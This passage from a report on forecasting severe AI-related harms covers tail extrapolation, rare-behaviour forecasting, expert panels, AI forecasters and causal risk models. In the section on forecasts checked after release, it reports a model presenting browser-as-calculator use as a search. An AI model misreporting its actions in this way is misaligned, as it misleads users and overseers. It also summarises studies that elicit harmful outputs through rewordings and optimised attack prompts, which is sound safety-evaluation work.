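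Choosing the threshold is just as difficult, because a low one lets ordinary incidents that follow a different pattern determine the fit, while a high one leaves hardly any data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of these methods, points out that only a small part of a sample carries information about the tail, however large the whole sample is. In the worked case, raising the threshold to $100 million shortens the extrapolation from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 but leaves only about four attacks. The standard error of α grows to 0.5, and the range for the severe rate widens to roughly 0.02 to 0.9.

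### Large terrorist attacks

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated the chance that at least one terrorist attack somewhere in the world between 1968 and 2007 would kill 2,749 people or more, the death toll of the attack on New York on 11 September 2001. Their database held 13,274 deadly attacks. They removed the 9/11 attack before fitting any models, so the deadliest attack left in the data had killed about 500 people.

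They fitted three curves to the attacks that killed at least ten people: a power law, a log-normal and a stretched exponential. Statistical tests could not determine which fitted best. To estimate the uncertainty within each curve, they used a bootstrap, in which a computer drew a new set of attacks at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, then refitted the curve and recalculated the probability. It did this 10,000 times. In a further run, the computer also chose a new threshold for each resample instead of keeping it at ten deaths.

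| Tail fitted by Clauset and Woodard | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Power law, threshold fixed at ten deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | 35% | 18% to 67% |

Their main result is that the central estimates range from 11% to 35%, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.003 to 0.011 a year. They chose not to average the models because an average can hide the disagreement between them and produce a falsely narrow range. Their power-law exponent of 2.4 describes the density of sizes and is equivalent to 1.4 in the formula used here.

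They also forecast the decade from 2012 to 2021 under three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks per year. With 400 a year, the models gave a 4% to 12% chance of another attack on that scale. With 2,000, about the status quo by their estimate, the chance was 19% to 46%, and with 10,000 it was 64% to 94%. The forecast depended even more on the number of small attacks than on the choice of model for the tail.

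These ranges can still be too narrow. In a published *Discussion* of the study, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) ran its code on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. The 90% ranges contained that probability about 90% of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. Other commentators suggested more flexible curves, such as the generalized Pareto. In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied that flexible curves can overfit when a high threshold leaves few events, and that the power law was the only candidate with a published mechanism that could produce large attacks. Nobody has a long enough record of AI-assisted attacks to test such a mechanism, so it seems safer to report estimates from several tail models, as Clauset and Woodard did.

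### Forecasting rare behaviour in a language model

Developers face a similar problem before they release a model. They may test it on a thousand queries, but the public then sends it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test.

They begin with the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a response sampled from the model for a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its *p* of 0.0001 still carries information. They convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a nearly straight line:

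ln(share of queries above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* negative.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of *n* queries in deployment should score near the level that one query in *n* exceeds, so they set the share to 1/*n* and solve for the score, ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. They then convert the score back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose, as an invented example, that one test query in 100 has a *p* of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds, so it goes from −6 to −4, then to about −2.7 and −1.8. The worst query in 10,000 would therefore succeed about 0.2% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time, even though no test query succeeded more than a few times in 10,000.

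To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores. Since 72% of the method's forecasts came within a factor of ten, a minority of large misses probably accounts for much of its average error. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

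Most of these tests used a convenient stand-in for harm, the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. A smaller test counted any response that contained a key term, and the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also found that the overall chance of a harmful answer can be high even when no single query is very likely to produce one, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

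In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate harm directly instead of using the stand-in. They alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, sample from that version, and weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model repeatedly. Such estimates are needed because asking once can miss harmful answers that appear over many tries. In their first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 tries.

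They then used 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test, because the set contained 25 versions of each request and the random split put versions of nearly every request in both parts.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) put the method of Jones and colleagues to a harder test. They applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They trace such errors to chance in the test sample, to a tail that curves away from the straight line, and to rare kinds of prompt that the test misses. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts would miss them all about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891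 prompts would contain about three. Their remedy, training the model until its tail is straighter, cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, though only with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour without extrapolating beyond the data. They search for progressively worse behaviour in stages and multiply the probabilities of passing each stage. For example, if one prompt in ten passes at each of four stages, the estimated probability is 1 in 10,000. Their prompts are strings of tokens generated by a mathematical rule, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

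### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave with what happened in deployment. The researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, and had the new model write another. The same automated graders counted bad replies in these simulations and later in real traffic. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

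OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast of a behaviour's rate was off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers may be able to fix. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model was about as accurate overall, but the simulation was more accurate for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

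These errors are far smaller than those of Jones and colleagues because the simulation counts behaviours that occur in the sample. The simulation cannot measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would still occur nearly 5,000 times daily. A harmful reply also leads to a severe event only if someone acts on it and succeeds.

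### Where the pattern can break

Extrapolation works only if large events arise in much the same way as small ones. In the worked example, most of the 40 attacks might be frauds against single companies, while a billion-dollar loss might require an attack on software that thousands of companies share. If shared-software attacks occur 0.1 times a year and half of them cause losses above $1 billion, they add 0.05 such losses a year. That would more than double the forecast for α = 1.3, yet three years of records would have a 74% chance of containing no shared-software attack. The rare prompts in Schwarzer and Niekum's experiment caused the same kind of error.

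Mixing different kinds of event can mislead even when the record contains all of them. Clauset and Woodard found that unconventional weapons have heavier tails than guns, knives and explosives, and when they fitted each type of weapon separately, their estimated probability of a 9/11-sized attack rose to 56%. But they also found the overall distribution of attack sizes strikingly smooth, and took this as a sign that small attacks carry information about large ones. Their evidence supports that conclusion for forty years of terrorism, but a three-year record of a new technology gives much weaker grounds for it.

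In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. They worry about disasters that nobody has imagined, which a curve fitted to past events cannot include. As a remedy, they offer Carpenter's proposal that insurers price hypothetical disasters.

The tail may also be shorter than the curve implies. Thieves can't steal more than their targets hold, and defenders may shut systems down once losses become obvious. If no attack could do more than $2 billion of damage, the worked case's rate for α = 1 would fall from 0.13 to 0.067. If the limit were below $1 billion, the rate would be zero. The record would look almost the same with either limit or with none.

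Trout and colleagues, however, think that incidents per use of AI are falling while the largest losses grow. They contrast a 2022 case, in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, with a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company blamed false statements by Google's AI search for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A few lawsuits are weak evidence of a trend, but growing losses would have a large effect on the rate of severe events. If every attack did twice as much damage, the rate of attacks above a fixed damage threshold would rise by a factor of 2^α, which is 2 when α = 1.

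Deliberate attackers add a further difficulty because they search for the rare prompts that cause severe failures. Jones and colleagues assume that queries in deployment come from the same source as those in the test and that adversaries do not adjust to the model's answers, but real attackers rephrase their requests. Angell and colleagues found that innocent-looking rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Once someone posts a working prompt online, others can reuse it, however rare it was among ordinary queries.

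### Near misses

The damage an incident causes is a poor guide to how close it came to disaster. A $10 million fraud may have had no chance of becoming a $1 billion one, while an intrusion that did no damage may have failed only because an engineer happened to be awake. Precursor analysis uses near misses like that intrusion.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 1979. Its staff read plant operators' reports of equipment failures, unplanned shutdowns and losses of power, and use a computer model of the plant to calculate how likely reactor core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event generally counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000, and reports significant precursors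 to Congress.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes how staff screened 165 reports in 2024, dismissed 141 at the first stage and analysed the other 24. They identified ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection rather than a report. There were 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. Both began when a plant lost its outside power supply.

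The same arithmetic can give a rate for the worked case. Suppose investigators found ten near misses in three years (these figures are also invented), and judged that eight had a 1% chance of becoming a billion-dollar attack and two had a 10% chance. The probabilities add up to 0.28, or about 0.09 severe events a year. The two worst near misses account for most of this rate, and if their true chance were 20%, it would rise to 0.16. The estimate also assumes that investigators hear of every near miss, and that every severe attack passes through a stage where, had it stopped there, someone could have recognised it as a near miss.

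Federal rules require reactor operators to report these events, and the NRC has a model of each plant for calculating the probabilities. An analyst of AI-assisted attacks usually has neither mandatory reports nor a ready-made model. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about an intrusion that did no damage, and the analyst must get the 1% and 10% from expert judgement or a causal model of the attack.

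## Forecasts from experts, forecasters and language models

Investigators rely on judgement when they estimate that a near miss had a 10% chance of becoming a billion-dollar attack, and so does anyone choosing between two reference classes. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities and ranges from people with relevant knowledge. An organiser writes a question that later events can settle, chooses a panel, and asks each member to give low, high and best estimates and to say how confident they are in the range. The members then compare their reasons and estimate again, and the organiser combines the second estimates.

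### The question and the panel

People often notice that a question is ambiguous only when an event almost resolves it. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute decided this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A foreign customer who had read the 50% as the chance of losing access to a model would have misunderstood the forecast.

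The Forecasting Research Institute also had to revise its first LEAP report. One question asked panellists to predict how other panellists would later judge the pace of AI progress, but the report presented the answers as probabilities of each pace. Readers pointed out the error in comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

An unclear briefing can badly distort a language model's estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models play panels of five cybersecurity experts and compared their answers with those of real panels. One briefing listed a 30% chance that a ransomware victim pays and a payment of $550,000 if the victim does. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000, although the question concerned the payment itself. After the researchers clarified the wording, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the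 human median.

The choice of panel can matter even more than the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), gave 0.12%. An organiser could therefore change the overall forecast greatly by changing the mix, so a report should say how the panel was recruited and give each group's answers separately. For the worked case, a sensible panel would include people who investigate intrusions, insurers who know what attacks cost, and generalists used to working from past frequencies.

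When nobody can check the main forecast for decades, the organiser can add questions that resolve sooner. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build small networks of such questions, chosen for how much the answers would change a forecast of AI risk. LEAP's cybercrime forecasts could be used this way. The median expert expected the FBI to record $25 billion in losses for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, and the real figure will be available long before 2050.

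### IDEA and Delphi

The IDEA protocol is named after its stages: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Group members first study the question and answer it alone, then discuss the anonymised answers and the reasons for them. Each member then gives a second estimate in private, and the organiser averages the second estimates without asking the group to agree.

In IDEA's four-step question format, a member gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and then the probability that the range contains the true value. Thinking about the extremes first makes it harder to fix on one number and build a narrow range around it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this format to reduce overconfidence in estimates of how much language models help attackers.

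Because panellists choose their own confidence levels, the organiser has to convert their ranges to a common level. Suppose a panellist in the worked case gives a low of 0.02 severe events a year, a high of 0.08, a best guess of 0.04 and 75% confidence. The simplest conversion to a 90% range multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/75, which gives 0.016 to 0.088. But this method can produce a negative rate, which is impossible. With the same best guess, a low of 0.005 and 50% confidence, the lower end would be −0.023 events a year.

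Ratios work better for rates. The panellist's 75% range extends a factor of 2 either side of the best guess. If the logarithm of the rate has a normal distribution, a 75% range covers 1.15 standard deviations each way and a 90% range covers 1.645. The factor for the 90% range is therefore 2^(1.645/1.15), or about 2.7, which gives a range of 0.015 to 0.11.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, panel members send written estimates and reasons to a facilitator, who circulates an anonymous summary. Members then revise their estimates until their answers stop changing much. Saeri and colleagues used this method for the MIT panel. Nobody can dominate through seniority or by talking most, and members in different countries never have to meet. But Lorenz and Fritz estimate that three rounds take three to four months, which is long in a field where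 new models appear every few weeks. A summary can also pull members' estimates towards the middle without giving them new information.

IDEA's open discussion is better for catching misunderstandings like the one about ransom payments, though it gives forceful members more influence. The private second estimate only partly limits that influence. Discussion seems worth that risk when a question uses a term as easy to misread as "AI-assisted".

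### Weighting experts by performance

Both methods usually give every member equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised an alternative, the classical model, in which experts also answer test questions whose answers only the organiser knows. For each question, the experts give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above the 95th percentile.

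Cooke's accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert's answers would differ from those proportions by chance at least as much as this expert's did. To calculate it, the organiser computes 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of questions and *s* and *p* are the observed and expected shares of answers in each of the four bands. The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least that large. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, but an expert whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

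Suppose two experts each give ranges for ten test questions. Five of the correct answers fall in the lower half of the first expert's ranges, four in the upper half and one above, for a score of 0.68. The second expert gives narrow ranges, and three correct answers fall below them, two in each half and three above, for a score of 0.0018. The first expert gets hundreds of times the second's weight, unless the second receives a very large bonus for narrow ranges.

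This strongly rewards experts for knowing the limits of their knowledge, which equal weighting does not do. But with only ten questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would miss three or more 7% of the time and lose weight through bad luck. In the ice-sheet study that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, performance weighting hardly changed the median forecast for 2050 under strong warming.

Finding suitable test questions is the harder problem for AI. An organiser could ask how many breaches banks reported last year, but a good answer would show only that the expert gives realistic ranges for ordinary quantities. Forecasting a type of attack that has never happened may need a different skill. A cautious compromise is to weight most of the panel equally and use the test to find members whose ranges are far too narrow.

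### Very small probabilities

Whole percentages work for a 4% yearly chance, but forecasts of the largest disasters are often well below 1%. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's baseline for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3% a year. On a form that accepts only whole percentages, an expert with that forecast would have to enter 0, which would mean the epidemic is impossible, or 1, which is more than three times the forecast. Allowing decimals solves the rounding problem, but few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%.

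Careless answers mostly push estimates of small probabilities up, since nobody can answer less than zero. If 99 people say 0.01% and one types 50% by mistake, the average is 0.51%, about fifty times what the others answered. The median stays at 0.01%, but it would also stay there if that person had meant 50% and had good reasons, so an organiser should read the rationales behind extreme answers before discarding them.

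One remedy is to have panellists complete the phrase "1 in …", which makes the tenfold difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 easier to see. Another is to give them a risk ladder, a list of familiar risks ordered by probability, to compare with the AI event. For example, Clauset and Woodard's estimates for a terrorist attack as deadly as 9/11 correspond to between 1 in 340 and 1 in 90 a year, and a panellist can say whether the AI event is more or less likely than that. The choice of risks may influence the answers, so the organiser can show half the panel a different ladder and compare the two groups.

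Members can also answer for a longer period or a lower damage threshold, where the probability is large enough to think about. Asking for two periods exposes contradictions. An expert who gives 4% for next year and 20% for the next 25 years must expect the danger to fall steeply, because 4% a year for 25 years comes to 64%. The organiser can then ask which answer the expert wants to keep. Splitting an event into steps spares members from estimating tiny probabilities directly, as chances of 10%, 10% and 5% multiply to 1 in 2,000. But the errors also multiply, so if each of the three estimates is twice as high as it should be, the product is eight times too high.

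### What the LEAP panel expects

The ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, is the most direct recent attempt to survey a panel on how often severe AI events will occur. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median probabilities of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If the rate is constant, these probabilities imply about 0.04, 0.05 and 0.018 events a year. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next most often from military systems.

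The panel's answers on timing show whether a constant rate describes its view. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens at all, happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives overall chances of 15.5% and 31%.

| Period | Chance that the event has happened by the end of the period | Implied rate per year within the period |
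|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2031 | 15.5% | 0.031 |
| 2032 to 2035 | 31% | 0.051 |
| 2036 to 2050 | 62% | 0.040 |

A constant rate of 0.04 a year fits well, even if the panellists took "by 2031" and "by 2035" to mean the start of those years, which would change the three rates to 0.037, 0.051 and 0.037. Ignoring the condition and reading the 50% as an outright probability would give 0.07 a year up to 2035, nearly double.

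The flat rate is a little surprising, since AI use is growing so fast. Perhaps the panellists expect defences to keep pace. The flat rate could also result from their uncertainty about the true rate. If the true rate is high, the first event probably comes early, so a long wait suggests that the rate is low. This makes a forecaster's implied rate fall over time, which could offset an expected increase in danger.

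Combining the medians in this way is only approximate, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. For example, three experts might give 90%, 62% and 30% for the event by 2050, and 50%, 80% and 20% for its happening by 2035 if it happens at all. Their medians are 62% and 50%, which multiply to 31%. Multiplying each expert's own two answers instead gives 45%, 50% and 6% for 2035, with a median of 45%. The implied rate up to 2035 is then 0.063 a year instead of 0.039. An analyst with the individual answers should calculate each person's rate and then take the median.

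A median also doesn't show how unsure the forecasters are. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts on the panel's early questions came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts, so a range that reflects only one of these is too narrow.

The same wave covered AI-related catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table also includes the experts' forecasts without a scenario and forecasts from AIRO's language models.

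| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills about 10% of humanity or more | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Rapid progress multiplies the experts' probability by more than twelve for 2030 and by five for 2050 and 2100. A consistent forecaster's overall probability is the average of their probabilities under each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. The weights should be the same for every date. If these two scenarios were the only possibilities, the overall figures for 2030 and 2050 would imply about a 25% chance of rapid progress, and the figure for 2100 would imply 38%. The implied chances probably differ because the figures are medians and because intermediate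 scenarios are possible, so readers cannot infer from the table how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is.

### AIRO's language models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) replaces the panel with four language models. The institute takes the highest scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and keeps one model per family. At the launch in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Every week, each model runs its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. AIRO publishes the unweighted median.

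For 2050, the models' answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two answers must both be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's much lower answer has little effect on the median. By the time of Harford's article in October, that figure had dropped below 5%. A change of that size within weeks may have more to do with the models than with the world, so forecasters who use AIRO would benefit from looking at several weeks' results together.

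AIRO's forecasts show a steeply rising rate, unlike the LEAP panel's forecast of smaller events. The models gave a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months, but their forecasts for 2030 and 2050 imply a risk of about 0.14% a year from September 2027 to the end of 2030 and 0.29% a year over the following two decades. Dividing the 2050 forecast evenly across the years would overstate the risk in the first 12 months by a factor of about 25.

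The institute also asks each model to forecast the best score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then to forecast the risk again assuming the score reaches the 75th percentile of that forecast. The forecast chance of a catastrophe by 2030 then rises by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. This increase is much smaller than the gap between LEAP's two scenarios, but six months of faster-than-expected progress is also a much smaller change than a leap to superhuman ability.

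### How well language models forecast

AIRO's forecasts for 2050 cannot be scored for decades, so the case for trusting them depends on questions that resolve sooner. ForecastBench, another Forecasting Research Institute project, scores forecasts on questions generated from data series, such as share prices, and questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

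Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It argues that superforecasters do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts, but the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. The institute acknowledges that its human baseline is ageing.

Tests against current human forecasters agree with ForecastBench, however. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance, after leading by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems now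 forecast about as well as the best people.

Success on such questions is weak evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities, because errors in those estimates barely change the Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the error adds (*p* − *q*)² to the expected score. A forecast of 5% when the true probability is 0.5% is wrong by a factor of ten but adds only 0.002. A forecast of 60% when the true probability is 50% adds five times as much. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 in *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, and a difference of 0.002 is only about 2% of that score.

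Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. It adds that researchers who tested models about a year earlier found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. AIRO's capability results depend on forecasting AI progress and on answering conditional questions.

Lorenz and Fritz tested language models on estimates closer to those in a risk forecast. Their simulated expert panels predicted how often AI agents would succeed at hacking tasks, given the results of other agents, and the leading models' predictions correlated with the real success rates at 0.91 to 0.98. On a question about malware, GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. But the simulated experts' ranges contained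 the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The simulated panels also differed from people on two quantities that directly affect a yearly rate, the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker.

### Circularity and shared training data

A language model that searches the web can find other people's forecasts and repeat them. Good Judgment cites an earlier ForecastBench finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none did better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

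AIRO's models could draw on LEAP's forecasts and AIRO's own earlier results, which are online, though no market offers a reliable price for a catastrophe in 2050. If AIRO and LEAP came to agree, the models might only be repeating published forecasts. At AIRO's launch, its figure for 2050 was three times the LEAP experts', so the models were not simply copying the experts, though the experts' number may still have influenced them. The institute could measure this influence by running the models with and without access to published forecasts. Lorenz and Fritz ran a similar test by withholding the names of the AI agents and benchmarks. On two of the three benchmarks, the correlation between the forecasts and the real results fell from above 0.9 to below zero.

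Models also share much of their training text, so they are likely to share mistakes. If *n* forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With an invented correlation of 0.7, four models count as 1.3. The real correlation for forecasts of rare disasters is unknown, because there are no outcomes from which to calculate the errors.

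Giving one model several roles adds even less variety. Lorenz and Fritz found that answers from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after each had seen a summary of the others' answers. Answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. An analyst can therefore get more independent opinions by using models from different developers and recording their answers before any discussion. Asking a model to adopt a particular worldview is no substitute for using different models. Researchers told Astral Codex Ten that a model asked to assume very fast AI progress raises all its AI-related estimates without working out the consequences of that progress.

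### The worked case's panel

Suppose five panellists estimate the rate for the worked case. After discussion, their best estimates (invented for this example) are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.09 a year. The median is 0.04, the mean is 0.048, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 0.042. The choice of average matters little here because the panellists roughly agree. If the highest estimate were 0.9 instead of 0.09, the median would stay the same but the mean would rise to 0.21.

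The panel's range has to cover both sources of uncertainty that Murphy and colleagues identified. Each panellist's 90% range extends a factor of about 2.7 above and below their best estimate, like the range converted earlier from 75% confidence. The spread of the five best estimates corresponds to a factor of about 2.6. Variances add on a logarithmic scale, so the combined factor is the exponential of √((ln 2.7)² + (ln 2.6)²), or about 4. The panel's estimate of 0.04 a year therefore has a 90% range from 0.01 to 0.16.

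If the rate is 0.04 events a year, the chance of at least one event in five years is 18%. That chance is 5% at the low end of the range and 55% at the high end. If the logarithm of the rate is normally distributed, the mean rate is 0.057 events a year.

The match with the LEAP experts' 0.04 is a coincidence, since LEAP's event can be an accident and has a damage threshold a hundred times higher. The panel's estimate is also not fully independent of those based on the incident record. Its members know that three years have passed without a billion-dollar attack, and some may have extrapolated from the 40 smaller ones. The organiser should ask them what evidence they used, so that whoever combines the estimates can avoid counting it twice.

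## Models that build the rate from the steps leading to harm

A causal model calculates the rate of severe events from the separate steps that lead to one, so it shows what attackers would have to do and which part of the attack makes such events rare. The panel's estimate of 0.04 severe events a year for the worked case shows neither. The first large causal model was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as Jackson and colleagues recount. It split a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them into a probability of catastrophe.

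### Trees and networks

The Reactor Safety Study used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches wherever a later step can succeed or fail. Analysts give each branch a probability and multiply the probabilities along each path. For example, suppose that out of 1,000 hypothetical attempts at a very large AI-assisted attack, 20% get into the target's network, 30% of those spread through it undetected, and 10% of those take control of systems that many companies depend on. Then 200 attempts pass the first step, 60 the second and 6 the third. If 20% of the attempts that pass the third step do at least $1 billion of damage, the 1,000 attempts produce 1.2 severe events on average.

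To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it, joining them with logic gates. An AND gate requires every condition to hold, so the probabilities multiply, while an OR gate requires only one. If an attacker can try both a deceptive email with a 10% chance of success and a software flaw with an 11% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.89, or about 20%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds a CHOICE gate for attackers who can use only one route because trying a second would expose them. If attackers split evenly between the email and the flaw, their chance of getting in falls to 10.5%.

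Bayesian networks can also represent a cause that affects several steps at once. Each node in the network is a variable with a few possible states, arrows run from causes to effects, and every node has a table of probabilities for each combination of its causes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that attackers have unrestricted use of a very capable AI model. With it they spread undetected 60% of the time, and without it 20%, which averages to the 30% in the event tree. They take control of shared systems 22% of the time with the model and 6% without it, which averages to 10%. Multiplying the averages gives a 3% chance of passing both steps. The correct calculation multiplies within each case before averaging:

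0.25 × 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.042.

The true chance is 4.2%, or 40% higher, because the same AI model makes both steps easier.

A forecaster can also use the network to reason from effects back to causes. If investigators report an intruder who spread undetected, the chance that attackers have the capable model rises from 25% to 50%, because intruders are three times as likely to spread undetected with the model as without it. The chance that the intruder goes on to take control of shared systems then rises from 10% to 14%.

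### The rate as a product

For deliberate attacks, the basic equation is

λ = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that every step succeeds × chance that harm passes the threshold.

In the worked case, suppose that 25 groups each make two attempts a year. The resulting 50 attempts include only campaigns ambitious enough to do $1 billion of damage, so there are fewer of them than the 200 serious attempts in the opening example. With the probabilities from the event tree, the rate is

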